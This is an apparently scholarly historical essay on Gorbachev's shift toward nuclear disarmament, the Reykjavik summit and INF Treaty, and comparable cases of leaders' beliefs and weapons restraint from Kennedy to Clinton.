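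Gorbachev also drew an argument against parity from the accident, and he tried it out on the former US president Richard Nixon. If one country kept arming and the other did nothing, he said, the stronger country would still gain nothing, because the weaker one could detonate its weapons on its own soil and slowly kill its enemy with the fallout. In late May he told a closed meeting of senior diplomats that nobody could win a world war or the arms race. Zubok dates the change in Gorbachev's thinking to these months and argues that he no longer regarded parity as enough to guarantee peace.

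The moratorium and the abolition plan came before Chernobyl, so it cannot explain them. It better explains the concessions that followed. That summer, in talks in Stockholm, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection of conventional forces for the first time. Gorbachev also promised to support a group of Soviet military experts who proposed, against the wishes of the military leadership, trading all the SS-20s for the Pershings. Some of the testimony about Chernobyl's moral effect, such as that of the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was recalled later, but the remarks to the Politburo and the diplomats were made at the time.

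Gorbachev's view of the United States was also changing, though less steadily. In July the French president, François Mitterrand, urged him not to treat American politics as fixed and told him that Reagan had common sense and intuition. Nixon said that Reagan was no longer among those who hoped to make the Soviet system collapse. Gorbachev still disparaged Reagan to his colleagues, even after he and Reagan next met.

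### Reykjavik, 11–12 October 1986

On 15 September Gorbachev wrote to Reagan to suggest a quick meeting in Iceland or London. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) point out in *The Reykjavik File* that an American briefing paper of 4 October predicted Gorbachev would be coy about his intentions. But that same day he told his staff to prepare proposals with "breakthrough potential". He warned them that without compromise the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race it would lose, because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. Documents published by Hoover Press show that he and Chernyaev were willing to override powerful institutions in setting the Soviet position.

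Gorbachev presented his proposals on the first morning. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he offered to halve strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each country could strike the other, and to substantially cut the heavy missiles that worried the Americans most. He would also remove all medium-range missiles from Europe without counting the British and French nuclear forces, and he would allow on-site inspection. In return, he wanted both governments to promise to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for at least ten years, and to confine research and testing on space weapons to laboratories during that time. The 1972 treaty limited missile defences so that neither country could expect to block the other's retaliation.

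Reagan called this encouraging but objected that the Soviet Union could move its mobile missiles from Asia back to Europe. He proposed replacing the ABM Treaty with a new treaty under which the United States would share its missile defences once they worked. Gorbachev did not believe this offer and replied that afternoon that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

Experts negotiated through the night and agreed on the outline of a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records that on Sunday morning Gorbachev accepted an American formula for the remaining medium-range missiles. Neither country would keep any in Europe, the Soviet Union would keep 100 warheads in Asia, and the United States could keep 100 on its own territory. Gorbachev then asked when the Americans would start making concessions.

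By the evening, the two governments' draft texts differed as follows:

| Subject | Soviet text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic weapons | Halve strategic weapons |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all strategic weapons, including bombers | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| Testing of space-based defences | In laboratories only | As far as the ABM Treaty permits |
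| After ten years | Negotiate a solution | Either side may deploy defences |

The two sides nearly agreed on what to eliminate. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the final session records Reagan saying it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev answered that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." They then returned to the question of testing. The American draft deliberately left out the word "laboratories" because Reagan's officials read the ABM Treaty as allowing tests outside them.

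Reagan said he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, his missile defence programme, and that conservatives at home were already attacking him. Gorbachev said Moscow would call him a fool if he cut Soviet missiles while the Americans tested weapons in space. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that he could have understood such a request about grain purchases, but this was a matter of principle. The American notes end with a polite exchange about Nancy Reagan. In the Soviet record, translated in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan adds that he thinks Gorbachev did not want an agreement anyway. Otherwise the two records differ only in wording and detail.

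### Why Gorbachev held out over laboratories

In *Mikhail Gorbachev (1931–2022)* (2022), James Timbie, who was at Reykjavik as an American arms control adviser, considers the demand a serious technical error. He argues that space-based defences posed no serious threat to Soviet missiles for the foreseeable future, and that Soviet scientists could have told Gorbachev so. Velikhov and Sagdeev had in fact been making that case. A country facing a missile shield can add warheads and decoys, which are far cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. Research that Ustinov and Andropov authorised in 1983 had produced about thirty possible countermeasures, which the designers estimated would cost a tenth as much as the American programme.

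Gorbachev seems to have half believed his scientific advisers. In March 1986 he suggested to the Politburo that they should perhaps stop being afraid of SDI. But Zubok notes that Velikhov's official commission on SDI may have equivocated, and that some weapons designers who called SDI a bluff were also asking for money to develop new military technologies. A leader with little technical knowledge could not easily tell whose advice to trust. Hunt and Reynolds also found a bargaining motive in the Soviet briefing papers, which was that ten years without American tests in space would give the Soviet Union time to narrow its lag in the technology.

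Gorbachev came close to an agreement because he was convinced that nuclear weapons should disappear, but he prevented one by insisting that all the issues be settled as a single package. Zubok thinks that talks on medium-range missiles alone would have succeeded. Reagan was equally attached to SDI, and neither man could have been sure of carrying out the larger bargain. Timbie thinks they would have faced a "titanic struggle" in Washington and probably in Moscow too. In the weeks after the summit, White House staff drafted a directive that left out the abolition of all nuclear weapons, and the Joint Chiefs warned that eliminating ballistic missiles alone would require large increases in conventional forces.

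The summit still settled much of the content of later treaties. On the flight to brief the NATO allies, Timbie listed what the leaders had agreed on, and his list covered the basic framework of both the 1987 treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991. Gorbachev did not withdraw the concessions he had made at Reykjavik, but at first he would not let the Americans accept them separately. Days after the summit, a Soviet spokesman still insisted that "we cannot divide this package", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Bars Separate Euromissile Pact*.

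### Separating the missiles from missile defence

Gorbachev made concessions in two steps. On 30 October 1986 he and Shevardnadze discussed with the Politburo a new position that would allow missile defence tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but not in space. The Americans would not discuss this position when Shevardnadze met Shultz in Vienna soon afterwards. On 26 February 1987 the Politburo decided to offer a separate agreement on medium-range missiles.

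Between these two decisions, the physicist Andrei Sakharov joined the argument. He had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, and Gorbachev released him from internal exile after Reykjavik. At an international forum in Moscow in February 1987, Sakharov dismissed SDI as a "Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. If the shield was so easy to get past, the Soviet Union had no reason to hold up cuts in missiles until the Americans abandoned it. The night before he spoke, von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, had visited him at his apartment. Stone predicted that SDI would collapse of its own weight. The KGB recorded the conversation and translated it for Gorbachev.

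The notes of the Politburo meeting do not support the idea that Sakharov was decisive, although the timing suggests it. The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) contains a translation. Andrei Gromyko, the veteran former foreign minister, was the first to suggest taking the SS-20s out of the package. Yegor Ligachev, a conservative on domestic reform, argued that the Soviet Union would win over public opinion at once without becoming weaker. Gorbachev came round to the idea but then hesitated, saying that "we need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI". When the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, brought up the British and French missiles, Gorbachev answered that there would be no war with Britain or France. He concluded that they should untie the package, partly to repair the damage from the Soviet Union's return to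 nuclear testing.

Nobody in these condensed notes mentions Sakharov or cheap countermeasures. The scientists probably made the concession easier by lowering fears of SDI, but the immediate reasons were political. Two days later a Soviet negotiator in Geneva handed over a paper proposing a separate agreement "without delay". The US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* reproduces the paper.

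Reagan, too, had more reason to settle. A scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened him, and the Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress. As the historian David Reynolds wrote in the New Statesman, Reagan no longer had any chance of getting the money he wanted for SDI.

### The terms of the treaty

When Shultz came to Moscow in April 1987, Gorbachev made a further concession by agreeing to give up the Oka, a new missile that was formally outside the negotiations because the Soviet military had tested it at a range of 450 kilometres. This shocked the military leadership. After a young West German landed a small plane beside the Kremlin in May, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with a more compliant defence minister and begin a purge of senior officers. Akhromeyev had also disliked the concessions and tried to resign, but Gorbachev persuaded him to stay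 and win over the rest of the military.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres worldwide, including the missiles for the 100 warheads that each country would have kept under the Reykjavik formula. The two governments had three years to destroy the missiles and their launchers. Von Hippel puts the total at about 2,700 missiles, of which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Both countries could remove the nuclear warheads first and did not have to destroy them.

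The treaty's inspection rules went well beyond those of earlier agreements, which had relied mainly on satellites. Each government declared where its missiles were and how many it had, and the other sent inspectors to check the figures, watch the missiles being destroyed and confirm that the sites had closed. For thirteen years each could also inspect declared sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first and ten times a year by the end. Inspectors stayed permanently outside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

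For decades Soviet governments had resisted inspection as a form of spying. But at Reykjavik, Gorbachev predicted that his side would demand stricter verification than the Americans. According to documents described in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Soviet negotiators did make most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspection.

### Economic decline and new ideas

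Scholars disagree about whether Gorbachev chose this course or circumstances forced it on him. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make the case for circumstances in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, the military took a far larger share of the economy than in the United States, and the country was cut off from the international production networks that were spreading new technology in the West. They argue that a country in this position had to reduce its commitments sooner or later, that even many hard-liners accepted this, and that the new ideas mostly followed from the decline.

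Robert English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) that economic decline does not determine how a government responds. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko had governed the same failing economy and kept arming. Much of the old elite would have preferred tighter discipline at home and continued confrontation abroad, and English thinks the Soviet Union could have gone on that way for years. In his view, Gorbachev chose differently because he listened to intellectuals who had been rethinking relations with the West for decades. Stein also finds that shifts in power and the arrival of a younger generation do not explain the direction of the change.

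The records contain evidence for and against an economic explanation. Hunt and Reynolds put military spending at 20 to 30 per cent of Soviet output, and Gorbachev's warning before Reykjavik about losing an arms race was plainly economic. But after the summit he told the Politburo not to touch defence allocations, and Zubok places the serious budget pressure at the end of 1988, a year after the treaty. Gorbachev may have been reassuring the generals, though scrapping missiles the country had already paid for could not have saved it much. Economic decline explains well why he wanted a calmer relationship with the United States, but less well why he accepted such unequal cuts or let American inspectors into a Soviet missile factory.

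Soviet security interests explain part of the treaty without any change in leaders' beliefs. In an interview with The Moscow Times (2012), Gorbachev said the entire leadership had come to see its deployment of medium-range missiles in Europe as a mistake, because it had brought the Pershings within five minutes of Moscow. Giving up the SS-20s to remove the Pershings was a sensible trade for a government that feared a surprise attack. Gorbachev was speaking 25 years later, but his account agrees with what Gromyko and Ligachev said in February 1987.

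### What another general secretary might have signed

Private records support the claim that Gorbachev's beliefs changed. Most clearly, he abandoned parity and grew more confident that the West would not attack. His dislike of nuclear weapons is harder to date, since the best-known evidence comes from later interviews. In one, he recalled refusing to press the button in a simulated nuclear attack. Many of the private notes come from Chernyaev, who admired Gorbachev, and the General Staff's archives remain closed.

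Gorbachev's change of mind also came only partly before his changes in policy. He stopped nuclear tests and announced the abolition plan before his thinking had changed very far, and the failures and successes of these initiatives changed it further, much as Stein describes. But he rejected parity before he made the unequal concessions of 1986 and 1987. In several of those he overruled or ignored his military advisers, most clearly when he left out the British and French forces and gave up the Oka.

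The main alternatives to Gorbachev in March 1985 were two older-style party leaders, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov. Neither had shown any sign of wanting deep disarmament. But the Politburo already wanted to resume arms talks, and Gromyko and Ligachev were the ones who proposed the separate agreement, so another general secretary might also have traded SS-20s for Pershings, perhaps some years later. He would probably have insisted on counting the British and French missiles, kept the Oka and resisted inspectors. The conservatives' support for the agreement is hard to interpret, because Gorbachev led the Politburo and had already put the proposals to Reagan when they spoke. Gorbachev's personal influence is clearest in the treaty's unequal cuts, its inspections and how quickly he reached it.

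## Other leaders compared: conversions without treaties and treaties without conversions

Reagan and Gorbachev each changed their minds to some degree, and a treaty followed. Other leaders changed their minds but signed no treaty, and some gave up weapons although there is no record that their beliefs changed. The table sorts eight further cases by whether leaders are known to have changed their minds and whether restraint followed. These are well-known episodes rather than a representative sample, so counting them proves little. They can still show whether restraint requires a change of mind and whether a change of mind is enough.

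| Who and when | Change of belief | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, 1962–63 | An old aim became urgent | A treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones |
| Richard Nixon, 1969–70 | No clear change | The United States gave up biological and toxin weapons |
| F. W. de Klerk, 1989–91 | No clear change | South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs |
| Mao Zedong, 1969, and Pervez Musharraf, 2002 | Fear of imminent nuclear war | More caution in border disputes, but no limits on weapons |
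| Robert McNamara, 1967 | Came to reject large missile defences | None at the time, and he announced a deployment |
| George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, 2007 | Came to support abolition publicly | Little |
| Jimmy Carter, 1979–80 | Came to distrust the Soviet Union | He shelved a signed treaty |
| Bill Clinton, 1998 | Came to fear biological terrorism | None, but more spending on defence against it |

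### Kennedy, Khrushchev and the 1963 test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war before Khrushchev agreed to remove them. On 5 August 1963 American, Soviet and British ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the American anti-nuclear group SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Wittner's *Looking Back* recounts that Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican. Kennedy used the visit to tell Khrushchev that he wanted a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev talked alone for more than three hours in December 1962. Shortly before Christmas, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the time had come "to put an end once and for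 all to nuclear tests" (American University, *JFK's AU Speech*, 2013).

The negotiations soon stalled over on-site inspections to detect underground tests. Khrushchev thought Washington would accept two to four inspections a year, and he persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to allow two or three. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed. Cousins returned in April 1963 at Kennedy's request. After six hours of conversation, Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding, but he said the next move was Kennedy's.

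Cousins suggested a speech. Kennedy had already been considering one, according to American University's *No Problem of Human Destiny is Beyond Human Beings* and Time's *Foreign Relations*, a news report of June 1963. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he and his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, didn't tell the Pentagon and the State Department about the speech until the last moment, in case officials tried to block it. On 10 June, at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He promised not to resume testing in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and announced new talks in Moscow. The negotiators there finished the treaty on 25 July.

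Neither leader had changed his mind about testing. Kennedy had supported a ban since 1956. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had suspended testing from 1958 until 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed, and their diplomats had been trying to negotiate a ban for eight years. The missile crisis made this old aim urgent. In an interview with the Boston broadcaster GBH, Cousins recalled the crisis as a personal turning point for both men. His testimony warrants some caution because the best accounts of his meetings come from his own memoir, and Wittner relies on it. But Khrushchev's letter and Kennedy's speech were written at the time, and both show the leaders giving the subject new attention.

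The most likely alternative president was Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost the 1960 election. He had been vice president in the administration that opened the test ban talks, so he might well have continued them. The speech is harder to imagine without Kennedy. Arthur Schlesinger, one of his aides, thought the State Department would never have proposed it.

Kennedy got much less than he had asked for. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that the Moscow talks were meant to produce a comprehensive ban. The negotiators could not settle the dispute over inspections, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support in the Senate conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere and better means of detecting Soviet tests. Kennedy agreed,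 and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. The treaty dealt with radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public for years, but did little to slow the development of new weapons.

### Fear at the nuclear brink

The political scientist Michael Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, offers a general explanation for Khrushchev's behaviour. When a country first acquires nuclear weapons it can reliably deliver, its leader may start a crisis by making threats that he expects to win concessions. If he then comes to fear that nuclear war is hours or days away, he will avoid any policy that might bring the danger back. Cohen argues that the leader must have felt this fear personally, and that knowing history or deterrence theory is not enough.

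Cohen takes the mechanism from laboratory experiments in which people who had seen frightening images, such as snakes or the attacks of 11 September 2001, accepted less risk than people who had not. The effect depends on a sense of partial control. People who believe they can do nothing about a danger, or that they control it completely, do not become much more cautious. Cohen argues that leaders in a nuclear crisis usually feel partly in control. But he warns that a leader who expects a foreign power to overthrow his government may feel he has no control left, and may then be at his most dangerous.

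Khrushchev fits the theory well. From 1959 he had missiles that could reach the United States, and he used threats to demand changes in Berlin. During the Cuban crisis he told his colleagues that they had started out and then become afraid. In December 1962 he said, "Of course I was scared." Afterwards he tolerated the Western presence in West Berlin and offered concessions on the test ban.

Cohen finds the same pattern in two other countries. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed border island, and Mao came to fear a Soviet nuclear strike. China moved its leaders out of Beijing and put its missile forces on their highest alert. It later agreed with Moscow on measures to prevent further clashes, and it never attacked Soviet positions there again. Pakistan fought a small war with India in 1999 and came close to another in 2002. President Musharraf "hardly slept"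 at the end of May that year. Violence in the disputed region of Kashmir fell in the following years, and Musharraf authorised secret talks with India.

Cohen considers several other possible reasons for this caution. The balance of military power hardly changed when the challenges stopped. Nuclear weapons were present before and after each crisis, so their existence alone cannot explain the difference. The Pakistani case is the weakest. The United States was also pressing Musharraf to restrain militants in Kashmir at the time, and Cohen concedes that the effect of this pressure is hard to separate from that of fear. Part of his evidence that Musharraf was afraid is the amount of newspaper coverage, which shows that the country was alarmed but reveals little about what Musharraf himself felt. Cohen's later book, *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, adds shorter studies of American, Chinese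 and Indian cases, but very few leaders have faced a nuclear crisis.

The theory also explains only why leaders become careful about starting crises, not why they pursue arms control. Mao and Musharraf became careful, but China and Pakistan both kept enlarging their arsenals. The theory doesn't cover Reagan or Gorbachev either, because neither went through a crisis in which he expected nuclear war within days. If a film, a briefing or a reactor accident helped change their priorities, fear must be able to influence leaders in ways that Cohen's account leaves out.

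### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and would never be the first to use chemical weapons. In February 1970 he also gave up toxins, poisons that living things produce. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, said in PBS's *Plague War* that the biological programme had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and employed thousands of technical staff.

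Meselson argued against biological weapons on the basis of American interests. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls visiting the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in 1963. A colonel showed him the building where anthrax spores were produced and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason to stop, because he thought the United States was safer if weapons of mass destruction stayed so expensive that hardly anyone else could afford them, and poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap one.

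Meselson wrote papers for several years with little result. But he was friends with Henry Kissinger, whose Harvard office was next to his laboratory, and after the 1968 election Nixon chose Kissinger as national security adviser. Meselson ran into Kissinger at Boston airport, and Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson sent him papers and a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal organism from space. Kissinger later told him that he had passed the novel to Nixon and that it had made a big impression.

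This is second-hand testimony about events half a century earlier, and Meselson is describing his own success. His account of the decision on toxins is more specific, and it suggests something other than a conversion. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins, and the State Department wanted to give them all up. Kissinger recommended a compromise that would have allowed toxins made by chemists, but Nixon chose the complete ban. Meselson says Kissinger told him that Nixon had cared only about a section Meselson had written on the president's authority and credibility. That section included a question borrowed from a Washington Post editorial, about how a president who had renounced nerve gas could accept botulism.

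Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for a review of biological weapons in April 1969. The military had little to lose by giving them up, because they work slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs objected, but Meselson thinks they mainly disliked the precedent of giving anything up. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the weapons were not useless, though, since secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. According to the review, Nixon wanted other countries to believe that the weapons had little military value, so that they would not build a "poor man's atomic bomb". It adds that renouncing germ warfare gave his government some relief from heavy criticism over the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

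Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, likewise attributes the renunciation to a decision-making process inside the administration, and also examines its unintended consequences. The restraint could be real even if Nixon's motives were not pure, but nothing in these accounts shows that he had changed his mind about weapons of mass destruction. The replacement test also does not suggest that he was essential. His opponent in 1968, Hubert Humphrey, had championed the creation of the government's arms control agency and would probably have been at least as receptive. Meselson may have been harder to replace, since few scientists had both a worked-out argument and a friend in the White House.

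### South Africa's six bombs

De Klerk went further than Nixon, who kept a large nuclear arsenal. When he became president in 1989, South Africa had six nuclear bombs and was building a seventh, according to *1989 in South(ern) Africa*. That November, after a cabinet committee meeting, he decided in principle to end the programme. He gave the written order on 26 February 1990, according to South African History Online. In July 1991 the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. De Klerk kept the bombs secret until March 1993, when he told parliament that his government had destroyed them.

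De Klerk explained the decision by saying that the threat had disappeared. South Africa had built the bombs when it feared attack from neighbouring states with Soviet support. The Los Angeles Times reported in *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* that by 1989 the Cold War was ending and 50,000 Cuban troops were leaving Angola. De Klerk later wrote in *South Africa*, an article for Gulf News, that keeping the weapons no longer made sense, and he doubted that it ever had. If he had held these doubts for years, no leader had to change his mind for the policy to change, because de Klerk, a sceptic, had replaced P. W. Botha, a supporter.

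The timing has suggested a racial motive. De Klerk ordered the bombs' destruction in the same month that he released Nelson Mandela, when negotiations toward majority rule were about to begin. Maria Babbage compares three explanations: a reduced threat, a wish to join the Western democracies, and fear of what a black-majority government might do with the bombs. She finds the last most plausible. De Klerk and most of the other participants denied it, but their denials carry limited weight because they had obvious reasons to deny a racial motive. South African History Online notes that the surviving records do not settle the question.

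For *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001), Peter Liberman interviewed dozens of people who had worked on nuclear policy. He found that security needs only weakly explained even the building of the bombs, because the threat was remote. He also examined the interests of the organisations involved and the effect of international pressure. An article in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, argues that de Klerk weighed the domestic risks and benefits rather than acting from moral conviction. It points out that South Africa joined the treaty more than a year after the order to dismantle, which would be odd if he had simply become convinced that disarmament was right.

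In all of these explanations, de Klerk's personal beliefs about nuclear weapons mattered less than his wider plan to end South Africa's isolation. That plan still depended partly on who was president. De Klerk had won the party leadership in February 1989 by only eight votes over the finance minister, Barend du Plessis, and nobody knows whether du Plessis would have moved as fast. But any president who chose a negotiated transition would have had the same reasons to get rid of the bombs first.

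### McNamara's argument against missile defence

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, shows how little a leader's conviction may achieve when someone else makes the final decision. He oversaw a large increase in the country's missiles. By 1967 he had concluded that missile defences would only make the arms race worse.

McNamara gave his reasons in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He argued that if the United States built a heavy defence against Soviet missiles, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to add enough missiles to overcome it. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon", according to the summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). Both countries would spend a great deal without becoming safer. He also acknowledged that the United States already had more warheads than it had planned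 or required, partly because it had overestimated Soviet plans. That month, Time quoted his warning of "a kind of mad momentum" in the development of new nuclear weapons.

Yet in the same speech McNamara announced that the United States would build a missile defence. The "thin" system would cost $5 billion and protect against China, which had only a rudimentary arsenal. The decision came weeks before the speech. On 2 August Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told President Lyndon Johnson that McNamara was drafting a speech to announce the deployment. In his note, printed as *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967), Rostow wrote that the system would also protect American missiles against a Soviet attack to a significant degree.

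McNamara had lost an argument inside the government. The Joint Chiefs were the main promoters of missile defence, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. A news report in the CIA's files, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, describes a generally favourable reaction in Congress. Johnson faced an election the following year and did not want opponents to say that he had left the country undefended. The Soviet Union was not a willing partner either. When Johnson met the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro in June 1967, McNamara argued for limits on defences, but Kosygin saw nothing wrong with a country protecting its people.

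The limits McNamara wanted came in 1972, four years after he had left the Pentagon, when Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev restricted missile defences in the ABM Treaty. It is hard to know how much credit he deserves. An expert at the Rand Corporation, a research institute close to the air force, told Time in 1967 that the deployment gave the United States a card to play in negotiations. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, also hoped that it would lead to talks. If they were right, the deployment, which McNamara had not wanted, helped to produce the treaty.

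### Four former officials and a world without nuclear weapons

On 4 January 2007 four prominent Americans called for the elimination of nuclear weapons in a Wall Street Journal article, *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007). Shultz and Kissinger were former secretaries of state, Perry had been secretary of defence, and Nunn had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. They wrote that nuclear weapons had been essential for deterrence during the Cold War, but they thought its end had made mutual deterrence between Washington and Moscow obsolete and that the greater danger was now the spread of the weapons to others.

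David Krieger (2007), in *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world*, observed that the proposal was less surprising than the people making it. Shultz had already been ready to abolish nuclear weapons at Reykjavik. The appeal was a much greater departure for Kissinger, who had made his name in the 1950s with a book on how the United States might fight a limited nuclear war. Even he may have been responding to new circumstances more than rethinking the Cold War, since the appeal defends deterrence as it had worked until then.

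The appeal won powerful supporters. The four men's follow-up article, *Toward a Nuclear-Free World* (2008), quotes approving statements from Gorbachev and from the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett. Soon after he became president, Barack Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons, and in May 2009 he met the four men in the Oval Office. The treaty he signed with Russia the next year set modest limits and left both countries with large arsenals.

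None of the four held an office with the power to order a reduction, and none had to bargain with a foreign government or win a vote. They could also agree much more easily on a distant goal than on what to do in the meantime. In January 2010 they published another article in the same newspaper, titled "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent".

### Carter and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan

Jimmy Carter changed his mind in the opposite direction. In his January 1977 inaugural address, he had called the elimination of all nuclear weapons an ultimate goal. According to an interview published by Bunk, he said in a speech that May that Americans should worry less about communism and seek better relations with the Soviet Union. In June 1979 he and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jimmy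 Carter* (1987), Carter said the treaty meant a cut of about 10 per cent in Soviet nuclear launchers. He had also proposed in Vienna that both countries lower the treaty's limits by a further 5 per cent every year.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December. Brezhnev sent an explanation that Carter considered dishonest, and on 31 December Carter told a television interviewer that his opinion of the Russians had changed drastically. He stopped grain sales to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to postpone its debate on SALT II, as Time's *My Opinion of the Russians Has Changed Most Drastically* reported. The Senate never voted on the treaty.

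By the definition used for Reagan and Gorbachev, this was a conversion, a new view of the adversary, and it worked against arms control. But it probably did not kill the treaty, which needed 67 votes in the Senate. Edward Rowny, a general who had resigned from the American negotiating team in protest, estimated that it had about 55 before the invasion. In his oral history, *Edward L. Rowny* (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers), he says it had been "dead in the water" for months. Rowny wanted the treaty to fail, but a January 1980 press report in the CIA's files also says that informal polls of senators had pointed to a possible defeat before the invasion. Reagan, then running for president, said the crisis had given Carter a convenient way to avoid losing.

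Carter's view of the treaty changed less than his view of the Russians, and he said he was only delaying it. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was hostile to the Soviet Union, told Time in *The Afghanistan action* that SALT was in both countries' interest whether their relations were good or bad. The United States had also begun turning toward rearmament before Carter changed his mind. He had approved the MX missile in June 1979, and two weeks before the invasion NATO had adopted its plan to base new missiles in Europe. OnePlanete's *How Jimmy Carter Became a Cold War Hawk* describes a president caught for years between Brzezinski, who wanted a build-up, and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, who looked for common ground. Vance was already losing that dispute when the invasion settled it.

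### Clinton and a novel about bioterrorism

Clinton's alarm began with *The Cobra Event*, a thriller by the journalist Richard Preston about an attack on New York with a genetically engineered virus. In a 1999 interview, which appears in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1999), Clinton said he had been impressed by what Preston said about his sources, which seemed "fairly credible". Andrew Liptak recounts in *Pathogen induced collapse* that Clinton asked John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, whether such an attack was plausible.

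In April 1998 Clinton called scientists and cabinet members to the White House to discuss the threat. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in Time's history of the national emergency medical stockpile, says he held the meeting because he had read the novel. An article reposted on Slashdot estimates that by the end of his presidency he had quadrupled biodefence spending to more than $400 million a year. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) criticised the government's spending as an exaggerated response to a work of science fiction.

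Clinton is one of the better-documented cases of a president taking up a subject because of something he had read. His concern quickly produced a policy but not restraint. An international convention had banned biological weapons since the 1970s, and terrorists would not sign an agreement anyway. But the convention had no system of inspections. Diplomats in Geneva were negotiating one throughout Clinton's second term and had not finished when he left office, and the talks collapsed after the United States pulled out. Meselson, who attended one of the meetings, blames the drug manufacturers' association, which assumed inspections would harm its members. The head of Merck later told Meselson that the company would have welcomed them.

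### What separates the cases

Nixon and Clinton each reportedly took an interest in biological weapons after reading a thriller, but Nixon gave up a weapons programme and Clinton bought medicines. They were offered different proposals. Meselson had spent six years on the case for renunciation, and Laird's review gave Nixon a set of options. Clinton's advisers offered him exercises, research and stockpiles, which nobody in Washington had much reason to oppose. Kennedy also had a ready plan, after eight years of talks, and de Klerk could follow the procedures of an existing treaty. Each leader's choice of policy depended heavily on what his advisers had already prepared and was not determined by his fear.

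Leaders' power to act on their views depended on their office. The four men who signed the 2007 appeal could persuade but not decide, and McNamara could decide only what Johnson would accept. Even the presidency was not sufficient. Carter could sign SALT II but could not get enough Senate votes for it, whereas Kennedy's test ban treaty received 80. This was partly because of what each treaty required of the armed forces. Kennedy had let them go on testing underground, while critics of SALT II thought it left the Soviet Union with an advantage in heavy missiles.

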